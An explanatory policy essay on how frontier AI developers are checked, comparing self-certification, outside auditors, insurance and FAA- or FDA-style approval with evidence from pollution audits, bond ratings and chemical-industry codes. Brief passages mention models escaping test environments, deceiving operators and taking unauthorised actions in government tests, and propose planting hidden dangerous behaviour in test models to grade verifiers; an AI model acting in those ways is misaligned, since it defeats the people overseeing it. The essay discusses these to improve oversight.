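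Legislative delay explains part of the history. California's law took effect in January 2026, more than two years after Anthropic published its first policy, and developers released several generations of models in between. But California's legislature had already passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required annual independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. New York's legislature passed similar provisions and then removed them.

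Neither provision required legislators to know more about AI than the developers did. A state can use an annual audit to learn what it does not know, so lack of expertise cannot explain why both states ended up without one.

Lobbying probably contributed, though its effect is hard to measure. Much of the industry opposed SB 1047. A draft of the June 2026 federal order proposed a 90-day review before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who said the president delayed signing after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. The signed order had a 30-day review. This sequence suggests that lobbying helped shorten the review, but officials may also have decided that three months was too long for a product that changes so quickly.

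The evidence for political choice is stronger because the administration stated its position. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. His action plan that July presented AI as a race with China that a hands-off policy would help America win. In March 2026 the White House proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Three months later, the administration restricted two leading models. It may have learned more about the technology over the spring, but its willingness to intervene had changed far more.

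Scarce knowledge largely explains why developers wrote the detailed thresholds and tests. It explains much less well why American legislators let developers judge their own compliance, or why they gave public officials so little power to check those judgments. The EU faced the same scientific uncertainty and also left the detailed thresholds to developers, but it gave its AI Office the power to test their models and order them off the market.

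## Field experiments: who chooses and pays the checker

The usual remedy for self-certification is an outside auditor, and the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire one. But the audited company normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently. Their paper, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), reports a two-year experiment testing an alternative with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, in western India.

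### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits the factory in three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator. The written safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report.

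A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Factories paid 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Random selection placed 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

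- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

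Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at factories still under the old rules. The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants, derived from the researchers' estimates.

| | Factories that hired their own auditor | Factories with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
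| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some readings in the old reports also appeared to be made up. At factories under the old rules, 73% of auditors' readings for fine particles in chimney gases were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory assigned to it than at one that had hired it. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from more honest firms joining the scheme. This is a reason not to rely on an AI evaluator's reputation if the developer can replace the evaluator.

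Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. This result is less certain than the one on reporting, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. Limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit. Better audits seem to have changed behaviour only where a bad report was likely to lead to a penalty. Audits under the White House accord carry no penalty, so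 even an accurate one might change little.

### Why the four changes are hard to separate

Every factory under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have required far more factories. The changes also depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee without auditing any better if no one repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not randomly assigned.

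Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old rules after the colleges had started checking readings there. The timing of these changes suggests that checking and accuracy pay mattered in their own right, but neither comparison was randomized.

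The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the package as a whole but weak evidence for any single part, such as random assignment. It lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors might eventually collude with the people checking them. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking, according to the evaluation organisation 3ie.

### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

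A change in the credit-rating business gives some evidence on the effect of payment alone. Rating agencies grade how likely a bond issuer is to repay. Investors used to pay for Moody's and S&P's ratings, but Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower an issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

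Comparing ratings of the same bond rules out a general improvement in borrowers' finances as the cause of the higher ratings. But S&P chose when to switch, and it may have changed other practices at the same time. The comparison also cannot show that the higher ratings were wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors, possibly because issuers share more information with agencies they pay. If so, an AI evaluator that takes no money from developers might be more independent but have less information.

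Having investors pay for credit ratings would not remove the conflict either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports evidence that agencies paid by investors may favour their clients' positions. The central fund in Gujarat avoided this problem because it had no stake in what the auditors found.

### Responsible Care: a code without a checker

The American chemical industry tried a code of conduct with no outside check. Its main trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association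 had expelled no one for falling short.

They used federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because companies chose whether to join. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at first. The study is good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, but it does not establish that it slowed it.

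It also covers only routine emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied accidents at 2,963 chemical plants. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) lists that study among those that found an improvement.

King and Lenox argue that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" because it makes careful members harder for outsiders to tell from careless ones. They suggest "informed outsiders" may need to impose sanctions. AI safety frameworks carry the same risk, since a careless developer can publish a respectable framework.

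The industry told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes later research by King, Lenox and a colleague, in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic chemicals. The industry changed several things, so this result can't be attributed to outside verification alone.

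### Proposals for checking AI developers

Two groups of proposals would put private checkers between frontier developers and the government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They would have secure access to confidential material, including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits.

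The proposal grades audits on four levels. The first is the best current practice, and the second requires more access and relies less on what the company says. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. An AI audit today therefore depends partly on the developer's honesty.

The second group relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state licenses to check developers against safety standards or goals. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball's "private governance" is voluntary, and developers who join would gain protection from some lawsuits.

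Legislators have taken up both versions. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO. California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from liability, but it failed this session. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

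| Design | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who licenses it | Who rechecks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | State regulator | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Frontier AI auditing | Developer, under standard terms | Developer, unless a better model emerges | New accreditation programme | Non-profit "auditor of auditors" |
| Regulatory markets | Developer | Developer | Government | Government |
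| Private governance | Developer | Developer | Government | Government |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer | Developer | Federal government | Federal overseers, who receive IVOs' reports |
| SB 813 (failed) | Developer | Developer | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Connecticut pilot | Developer | Developer | Consumer-protection department | Consumer-protection department |
| Mandatory insurance | Developer chooses its insurer | Developer, through premiums | Insurance regulators | Nobody directly, but the insurer pays for mistakes |

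Under all the AI proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their own checkers. The proposals' main safeguard is government oversight of the checkers, which Gujarat already had under its old rules. The regulator there certified auditors and could disqualify them, yet auditors still falsely reported compliance in more than a quarter of their readings. Licensing checkers seems to do little good unless someone regularly repeats part of their work.

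To limit the conflict of interest, Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties, require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Their "auditor of auditors" would resemble the body that has overseen American financial auditors since 2002. The reform that created that body left companies paying their own auditors. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms periodically, although three former heads of the securities regulator supported doing so.

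Financial dependence is already a problem for AI evaluators. Many are small, and Tech Policy Press warns that they can easily come to depend on the companies whose products they assess. A legal shield like the one in SB 813 would increase the pressure on evaluators to approve by making a favourable certificate more valuable. Similarly, S&P's ratings rose only where the issuer stood to gain more from a higher rating or probably paid more. Connecticut's weaker legal benefit creates less of this pressure but gives developers less reason to take part.

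### Would insurers check more carefully?

The AI Frontiers essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. A verifier that wrongly approves a dangerous model may keep its fee, but an insurer that underestimates the danger must pay the claims. The Institute for Law & AI, which republished the essay, argues that insurers act as private regulators because safer customers cost them less. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how people drive.

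Insurance improves incentives, but it works best when accidents are frequent. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The premium would have to be $10 million to cover the expected loss. An insurer that puts the chance at 0.1% could charge $1 million and win the business, and it would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. The developer would end up with the most optimistic insurer, much as a borrower may end up with the most optimistic bank.

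Insurers also have no added financial reason to prevent damage above the policy's limit. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against AI disasters and charge developers a compulsory fee based on their risk. That would help with losses too large for private insurers, but Trout concedes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

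Insurers may not want the job. According to Tech Policy Press, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, and another insurer called the technology too much of a "black box". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers cannot see how customers govern their AI systems or whether promised safeguards exist. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. CSIS would combine licensed IVOs with a federal backstop for insurers, so insurance would rely on independent verification rather than replace it.

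### What would a repeat test measure?

Gujarat's auditors had an easier technical task than AI evaluators do. They measured known pollutants against fixed limits, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of chimney gas. The engineering colleges used the same equipment and procedures, so a large and consistent gap between their readings and the auditors' pointed to false reporting.

Evaluators have no comparable limit for several catastrophic AI risks. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had reached the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, and no instrument could settle the question. If a regulator paid evaluators for agreeing with a second evaluator, it would reward them for guessing the other's answer. This makes accuracy pay the hardest part of the Gujarat package to copy.

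Repeat checks would work better for factual claims. An outsider can test whether a safeguard is running, whether a company restricts access to model weights, or whether it completed a promised evaluation before release. An unannounced check might have caught the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers much sooner.

Random assignment and central payment do not require an agreed measure of risk, and Anthropic has itself proposed assigning evaluators at random. The practical difficulty is that there are few qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they did broadly similar work. An AI evaluator may specialise in biology or cybersecurity and need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need such time to get started, but these would also give an evaluator more time to grow close to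 the company.

### Can private verifiers write better standards?

Supporters see the lack of agreed measures as a reason to use IVOs. Fathom, a non-profit that turned Ball's idea into model legislation, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that government cannot keep pace with the technology. It wants the government to set the safety outcomes and competing private experts to verify them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom writer, compares this to an "independent crash test", as opposed to an audit of whether a company kept its promises. Such a test could catch a dangerous model even if the developer had followed its own framework.

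A 2026 Fortune article supporting the FRONTIER Act adds that paid verification could become its own field, with expertise outside the developers and a firmer basis for insurance. This is plausible, since METR and Britain's AI Security Institute have already found problems that were not apparent from developers' published frameworks, and a steady market could support many more such teams. Private bodies can also revise a test in weeks, while an agency may need years to change a rule.

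But speed does not ensure that the tests get stricter. IVOs would compete to give developers what they want, which may be a quick and favourable certificate. The government's outcome standard would limit this only if officials could tell when an IVO's tests fell short of it, which requires some of the expertise that IVOs are meant to supply. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* accepts that only government can set baselines that bind everyone.

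Officials could compare verifiers by planting known flaws in a model, without first agreeing on how to measure every risk. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. A public body could train a hidden dangerous behaviour into a test model, give the model to several verifiers and publish which ones found it. The regulator would know the right answer, as the colleges did in Gujarat, and could base licences or pay on the results. Verifiers might become good at finding planted flaws and still miss natural ones, so the public body would have to keep changing the flaws and would need its own skilled staff to design them.

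## Argument by analogy: do the precedents carry over to AI?

Airliners, corporate loans and drugs have little in common with AI models as products, so the precedents matter only where a mechanism that caused problems in aviation, banking or drug approval would also operate at an AI developer. Four such mechanisms lead to predictions specific enough that evidence about AI could contradict them.

### Four predictions

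Developers' risk estimates will probably drift down where crossing a threshold would be expensive. The firm produces the estimate that its own costs depend on, and it has more reason to recheck an inconvenient result than a welcome one. German banks gave lower estimates of the same company's default risk where those estimates affected how much capital they had to hold. An outside evaluator could test for this in AI by assessing a developer's models before seeing the developer's results. Finding that the developer's estimates were lower than the evaluator's mainly for models near a threshold would support the prediction. A similar gap for all models would more likely reflect an honest difference in method.

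The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which is the opposite of what the prediction implies. But developers can also move the threshold, which banks could not do. Anthropic made its automated-research threshold harder to reach a week before assessing its models. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, blames competition for Anthropic's retreat from its earlier safety guarantee and says that OpenAI cut its testing time before release. A study that compared only risk estimates would miss these changes.

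Developers are also likely to describe changes in ways that avoid review. When a rule exempts minor changes, the firm usually decides which changes are minor. Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, so the FAA paid it little attention.

The Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for legislators that Anthropic (2026) published in June, would allow this. A developer would have to publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and abilities, only if the model was materially more capable than any it had already deployed or had materially weaker safeguards. If "materially" meant 10%, five successive updates of 9% would raise capability by 54% without requiring a system card, because the rule compares each update with the models before it. The risk reports that the framework requires every six months would narrow this gap, but comparing each model with the last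 one that had a system card would close it. Outsiders could test the prediction by measuring whether the updates that developers call minor add up to a large change.

Companies that run their own tests can choose which results to publish, so unfavourable results are likely to reach the public less often than favourable ones. Researchers found this pattern for antidepressants by comparing FDA reviews with medical journals. A similar comparison for AI would need a complete list of the tests a developer ran. If the published results closely matched that list, the prediction would be wrong. Developers have disclosed some embarrassing incidents, but without such a list outsiders can't tell how many they left out. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that an audit of whether a developer followed its own framework would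 not reveal omissions from its reports. Khan suggests that developers also file unredacted versions of those reports with a regulator.

The prediction that public expertise will decay has the weakest support. Low pay may explain the FAA's gaps in knowledge about the 737 MAX as much as delegation does. Governments had little AI expertise to lose, so for AI the prediction is that they will fail to build it. An agency without that expertise would depend on developers' test methods, be unable to reproduce their results and lose trained staff to those companies. Britain's AI Security Institute provides evidence against the prediction, since it found unauthorised actions by models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in tests in July. Britain paid for this public team while developers were still writing their own rules, so delegation need not prevent a government from building expertise.

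### Five differences

| | Aircraft, banking and drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed measures of risk | Crashes, defaults and deaths, plus well-established tests | Tests of some skills, but no accepted measure of loss of control or automated research |
| Frequency of informative failures | Thousands of loan defaults; few crashes, but millions of flights | Many minor incidents, no catastrophe |
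| Reversibility of harm | Severe for victims, but limited to one fleet, bank or drug | Possibly permanent and worldwide |
| Speed of change | Five years to certify the 737 MAX; seven to eight years for a typical drug | New models every few months |
| Number of firms | Two main makers of large airliners, dozens of banks with approved models, hundreds of drug companies | Between about five and a dozen |

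The figure for drugs comes from *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. Khan counts roughly five frontier AI companies, while Thomas expects perhaps a dozen developers to fall under a new regulator.

A developer can withdraw an AI model more easily than it can undo the harm the model has caused. Anthropic suspended two models worldwide within a day of the government's order in June, faster than an airline could replace a grounded fleet. A developer can do this only while it controls the weights, so it cannot recall a model that thieves have copied or that it has published for download. Withdrawing a model also would not stop an epidemic that someone had already started with its help.

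### Why years without a catastrophe prove little

A bad estimate can be corrected quickly when failures are frequent. In the German data, banks estimated an average default probability of 1.8%, which implied about 4,300 defaults across nearly 238,000 yearly loan observations. About 6,200 occurred. If defaults were independent, the total would typically vary by about 65 by chance. Defaults cluster in recessions, but even if clustering made the typical variation ten times as large, the gap of 1,900 would be nearly three times that larger figure.

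Flights can also correct an estimate, but with much greater harm. Suppose a manufacturer says that a new airliner will have one fatal crash in ten million flights, but the true rate is one in 250,000. A fleet of 350 aircraft flying four times a day makes about 500,000 flights a year, so it would have two fatal crashes a year on average. If the manufacturer were right, the chance of two or more in a year would be only about 1 in 800. Regulators would therefore know within a year or so that the estimate was badly wrong, but hundreds of people might already have died.

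Suppose an AI developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, when it is really 1 in 50. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a 99% chance of happening if the developer were right, and an 82% chance if the risk were 1 in 50. Someone who began by considering the two figures equally likely would end the decade only 55% confident in the developer's. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 1 in 1,000 would take almost 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Five similar developers would together need about 600 years, and each will replace its model within two.

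Banks have the same problem with extreme losses. They can use data on ordinary defaults to correct their estimates for an average year, but no bank has enough history to check the Basel formula's estimate of losses in a one-in-1,000 year.

Near misses offer a partial solution, and aviation learns a great deal from them. An AI regulator could count how often models escape from test environments or deceive their operators. But to estimate the risk of disaster, it would also need to know how often such incidents would escalate. With 100 serious incidents a year, the yearly risk of disaster would be 0.1% if 1 in 100,000 escalated, but nearly 10% if 1 in 1,000 did.

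### What the differences imply for delegation

Rare failures and irreversible harm make delegation more dangerous, because a developer's errors in judging risk are more likely than an agency's to favour release, and experience will not correct them in time. The agency's estimates could be just as wrong, since it also has no past catastrophes to learn from.

The lack of agreed measures is a problem whether developers certify themselves or an agency does it. Without such measures, outsiders can't show that a developer's judgement was too lenient, and an agency that took over would have little to write in its rules. This is a reason to fund better tests, but it does not by itself favour either arrangement.

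AI is harder to regulate directly than these industries mainly because it changes faster. A standard FDA review takes about a year, and a developer might replace its model twice in that time. The small number of AI developers partly offsets this. If five developers each released three major models a year, an agency would have 15 to evaluate. Khan reads an earlier House draft of the FRONTIER Act as implying about $100 million a year for the federal testing centre, which would allow almost $7 million per model if the centre did nothing else. She expects a shortage of expert staff to limit the centre more than the cost of computing. But in such a small industry, each company is large enough to put heavy political pressure on its regulator.

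### FAA-style testing

Amodei argues that frontier AI now resembles cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a system that failed the tests. He adds that the most powerful systems may soon look more like nuclear materials than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

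The best argument for this approach is that someone outside the company examines a model before the public bears the risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time, and that critics would probably accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. It is fair to suspect this of any large company that asks for regulation, but these rules would cover only developers that could afford the tests, since they would apply only to those that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

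Amodei suggests that the evaluator could be a government agency "similar to the FAA", but the FAA leaves much of the work of certifying aircraft to manufacturers, as it did on the 737 MAX. An agency that worked the same way would let Anthropic's employees sign most of the findings that Anthropic's models were safe.

Anthropic's framework would also have the developer write its own safety framework, a task that the FAA keeps for itself. The developer would then follow that framework and certify each year that it had complied. Anthropic's framework is stricter than aviation practice in other respects. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review that included any disagreements. Boeing's authorized representatives had no comparable right to publish their doubts about MCAS.

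*Certified Safe* (2024) follows the FAA's procedure for approving new designs more closely. A developer would need authorisation before training any model above a threshold of computing power. While the model was training, the regulator would draw up a list of requirements for its release, and the developer would plan tests to meet each one. The model could go on sale only after it had met them all, and the certificate would state how the developer could deploy it. Starting the process before training would let the regulator watch a model that the developer might otherwise use internally for months.

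*Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation's record of two deaths since 2010, at over ten million flights a year, as evidence that the FAA's process works. Like the Special Committee's figures, this record covers only American airlines, so it leaves out both 737 MAX crashes.

The most serious objection is that the FAA based its requirements on decades of flying and crash investigations, and no such history exists for catastrophic AI risks. *Certified Safe* itself lists writing a complete set of requirements and devising reliable tests for them among its five main challenges. Until someone solves these problems, a certificate could show only that a model had passed the tests available at the time.

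### From Anthropic's framework to its bill

In the autumn, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe provisions that were mostly weaker than those in the June framework.

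| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' qualifications | Government standards and possibly licences | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Power to block a model | Options include direct action by an agency or a lawsuit | Only a federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Grounds for blocking | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
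| State laws | Congress overrides them only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Later changes | An agency reviews which developers are covered and may update guidance | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). This is partly true, because the framework had listed court enforcement among its options. But the draft chose the more cautious option and made it harder to use. Under the framework, an evaluator's finding of significant risk could itself justify action. Under the draft, by Hashim's account, Commerce would have to make its own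 case, and the court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that nothing in the draft told the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Anthropic's draft was also weaker on evaluators than the June House draft, under which a federal official would license and oversee them, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. But Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research.

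Amodei conceded some of the criticism in December. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, printed his statement in full. He said the draft overrode state law too broadly and that he had not read it, but he still defended making officials justify blocking a model. In his view, an agency with unlimited discretion never has to develop a rigorous process and may become lenient, while one that must explain itself to a court tends to be stricter in practice.

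This argument supports judicial review, but does not require the agency to win in court before acting. The FDA has to give reasons and a company can appeal, but the drug stays off the market during the appeal. Mowshowitz wants the same order for AI, so that the government can block a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards. A rough calculation shows why the order matters. If a month's delay costs a developer $500 million and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a month's pause is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the catastrophe. A court that required proof of imminent danger would probably want much stronger evidence than a 0.5% chance.

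Amodei has since proposed principles for legislation that are stronger than the draft bill, in his essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that, under these principles, government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block internal training and use as well as public release. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei also wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because a single careless company could put the public at risk.

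### FDA-style approval

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto what the firm does next. Each part strengthens the other. The regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results to make its decision, and the firm tests more thoroughly because the regulator's standard is higher than its own. A drug company also wants a good reputation with the FDA because most of its profit will come from newer drugs that still need approval. This incentive should be at least as strong for AI developers, whose models become outdated within months.

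Carpenter and Ezell do not recommend simply copying the FDA. They list conditions that make approval workable for drugs:

- The regulator can identify the product and the firms that make it.
- Tests can detect the likely harms and measure how often they occur.
- The regulator can see that a company is developing or testing a product.
- The industry has few enough firms for the regulator to follow.

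Frontier AI meets the last condition easily, but the others only in part. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, whereas a developer can change an AI model's instructions, give it new tools or remove a safeguard without retraining it. Other companies may then build their own products on the model. Carpenter and Ezell also point to Knightian uncertainty about AI, in which nobody can assign a reliable probability to a harm. By contrast, FDA reviewers know to look for harms such as liver damage and have statistical methods for measuring them.

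These are good objections to approving an AI model once and then leaving it alone, but weaker objections to a veto, because uncertainty about a product's dangers is also a reason to keep it off the market. A regulator could approve a model for specified uses with specified safeguards and require a new application when either changed. This would cause delays, and the regulator would have to decide which changes mattered, which is the judgment that went wrong with MCAS.

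### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

In early June 2026, OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal legislation. Under the proposal, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and expertise. It could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

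The blueprint is attractive because no official could hold back a model for political reasons, and an understaffed agency could not stall the whole industry. The public would still learn things from a mandatory evaluation that it otherwise would not. The blueprint also requires less advanced science than a licensing system does, because CAISI could report its findings without deciding how much risk was too much.

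Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from controlling releases is a legitimate aim, but she objects that publicity and liability cannot undo a catastrophe that CAISI had warned about. The deadline makes this worse, since the requirement would be weakest when the agency was most overloaded. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

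Until 1962, the FDA worked under a similar deadline, which *Certified Safe* gives as 60 days. OpenAI's version would be weaker, because even a timely objection from CAISI would not stop the release.

Khan also questions who would define the danger. The blueprint calls for CAISI to develop its measures of recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of better ones) with AI companies, using data those companies supply. The companies would therefore shape the measures that the government publishes. Khan accepts that CAISI needs industry's knowledge, but she wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final say over the measures.

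### Supervised self-regulation

In the United States, an industry-funded body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes most of the rules that brokers follow. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves those rules and can change them. Every brokerage firm must join, and FINRA can fine a member or ban it from the business. Thomas proposes a similar body for AI, built on the Frontier Model Forum, an association that nearly all the leading developers have already joined. Congress would make membership compulsory and create an agency to supervise it.

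An AI body modelled on FINRA would bind all developers to the same rules, which would address Anthropic's complaint that a careful company loses ground to careless rivals. It could also keep up with the technology better than a statute. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission then has 60 days to reverse them. An AI body could update its tests in the same way, and its fee income would let it pay salaries closer to what developers pay.

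A 2024 article from CEPA, a policy research centre, recommends a different model for AI, taken from the electricity industry. After blackouts in 2003, Congress let an industry association write and enforce reliability standards for the grid, subject to approval by a federal commission. The article acknowledges the risks of capture and lax standards, and says an equivalent commission for AI would need its own technical expertise.

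FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so no single brokerage can dominate it. In Thomas's proposal, each of perhaps a dozen AI developers would have a seat on the board. He thinks independent directors and an active agency could contain their influence, and that a dozen companies would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. He may be right about supervision, but the developers could still end up setting the standard. Rivals have a reason to report one another's breaches, but they also share an interest in keeping compliance costs low. In the theory of delegation, consulting a second informed party is advisable only if the two do not collude, and this body would need an exemption from competition law so that its members could coordinate.

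The self-regulatory bodies in the precedents also got frequent feedback. A blackout shows that a grid standard was too weak, and cheated investors complain. If an AI body set its safety threshold too low, years might pass before anyone could tell.

### Where the proposals disagree

| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who can refuse a release |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Regulator, for each model | Regulator |
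| FDA-style approval | Regulator | Regulator |
| Anthropic's June framework | Developer | Agency or court, depending on the option chosen |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress and CAISI, with help from developers | Nobody outside the company |
| Supervised self-regulation | Industry body, with an agency's approval | Industry body, with an agency in reserve |

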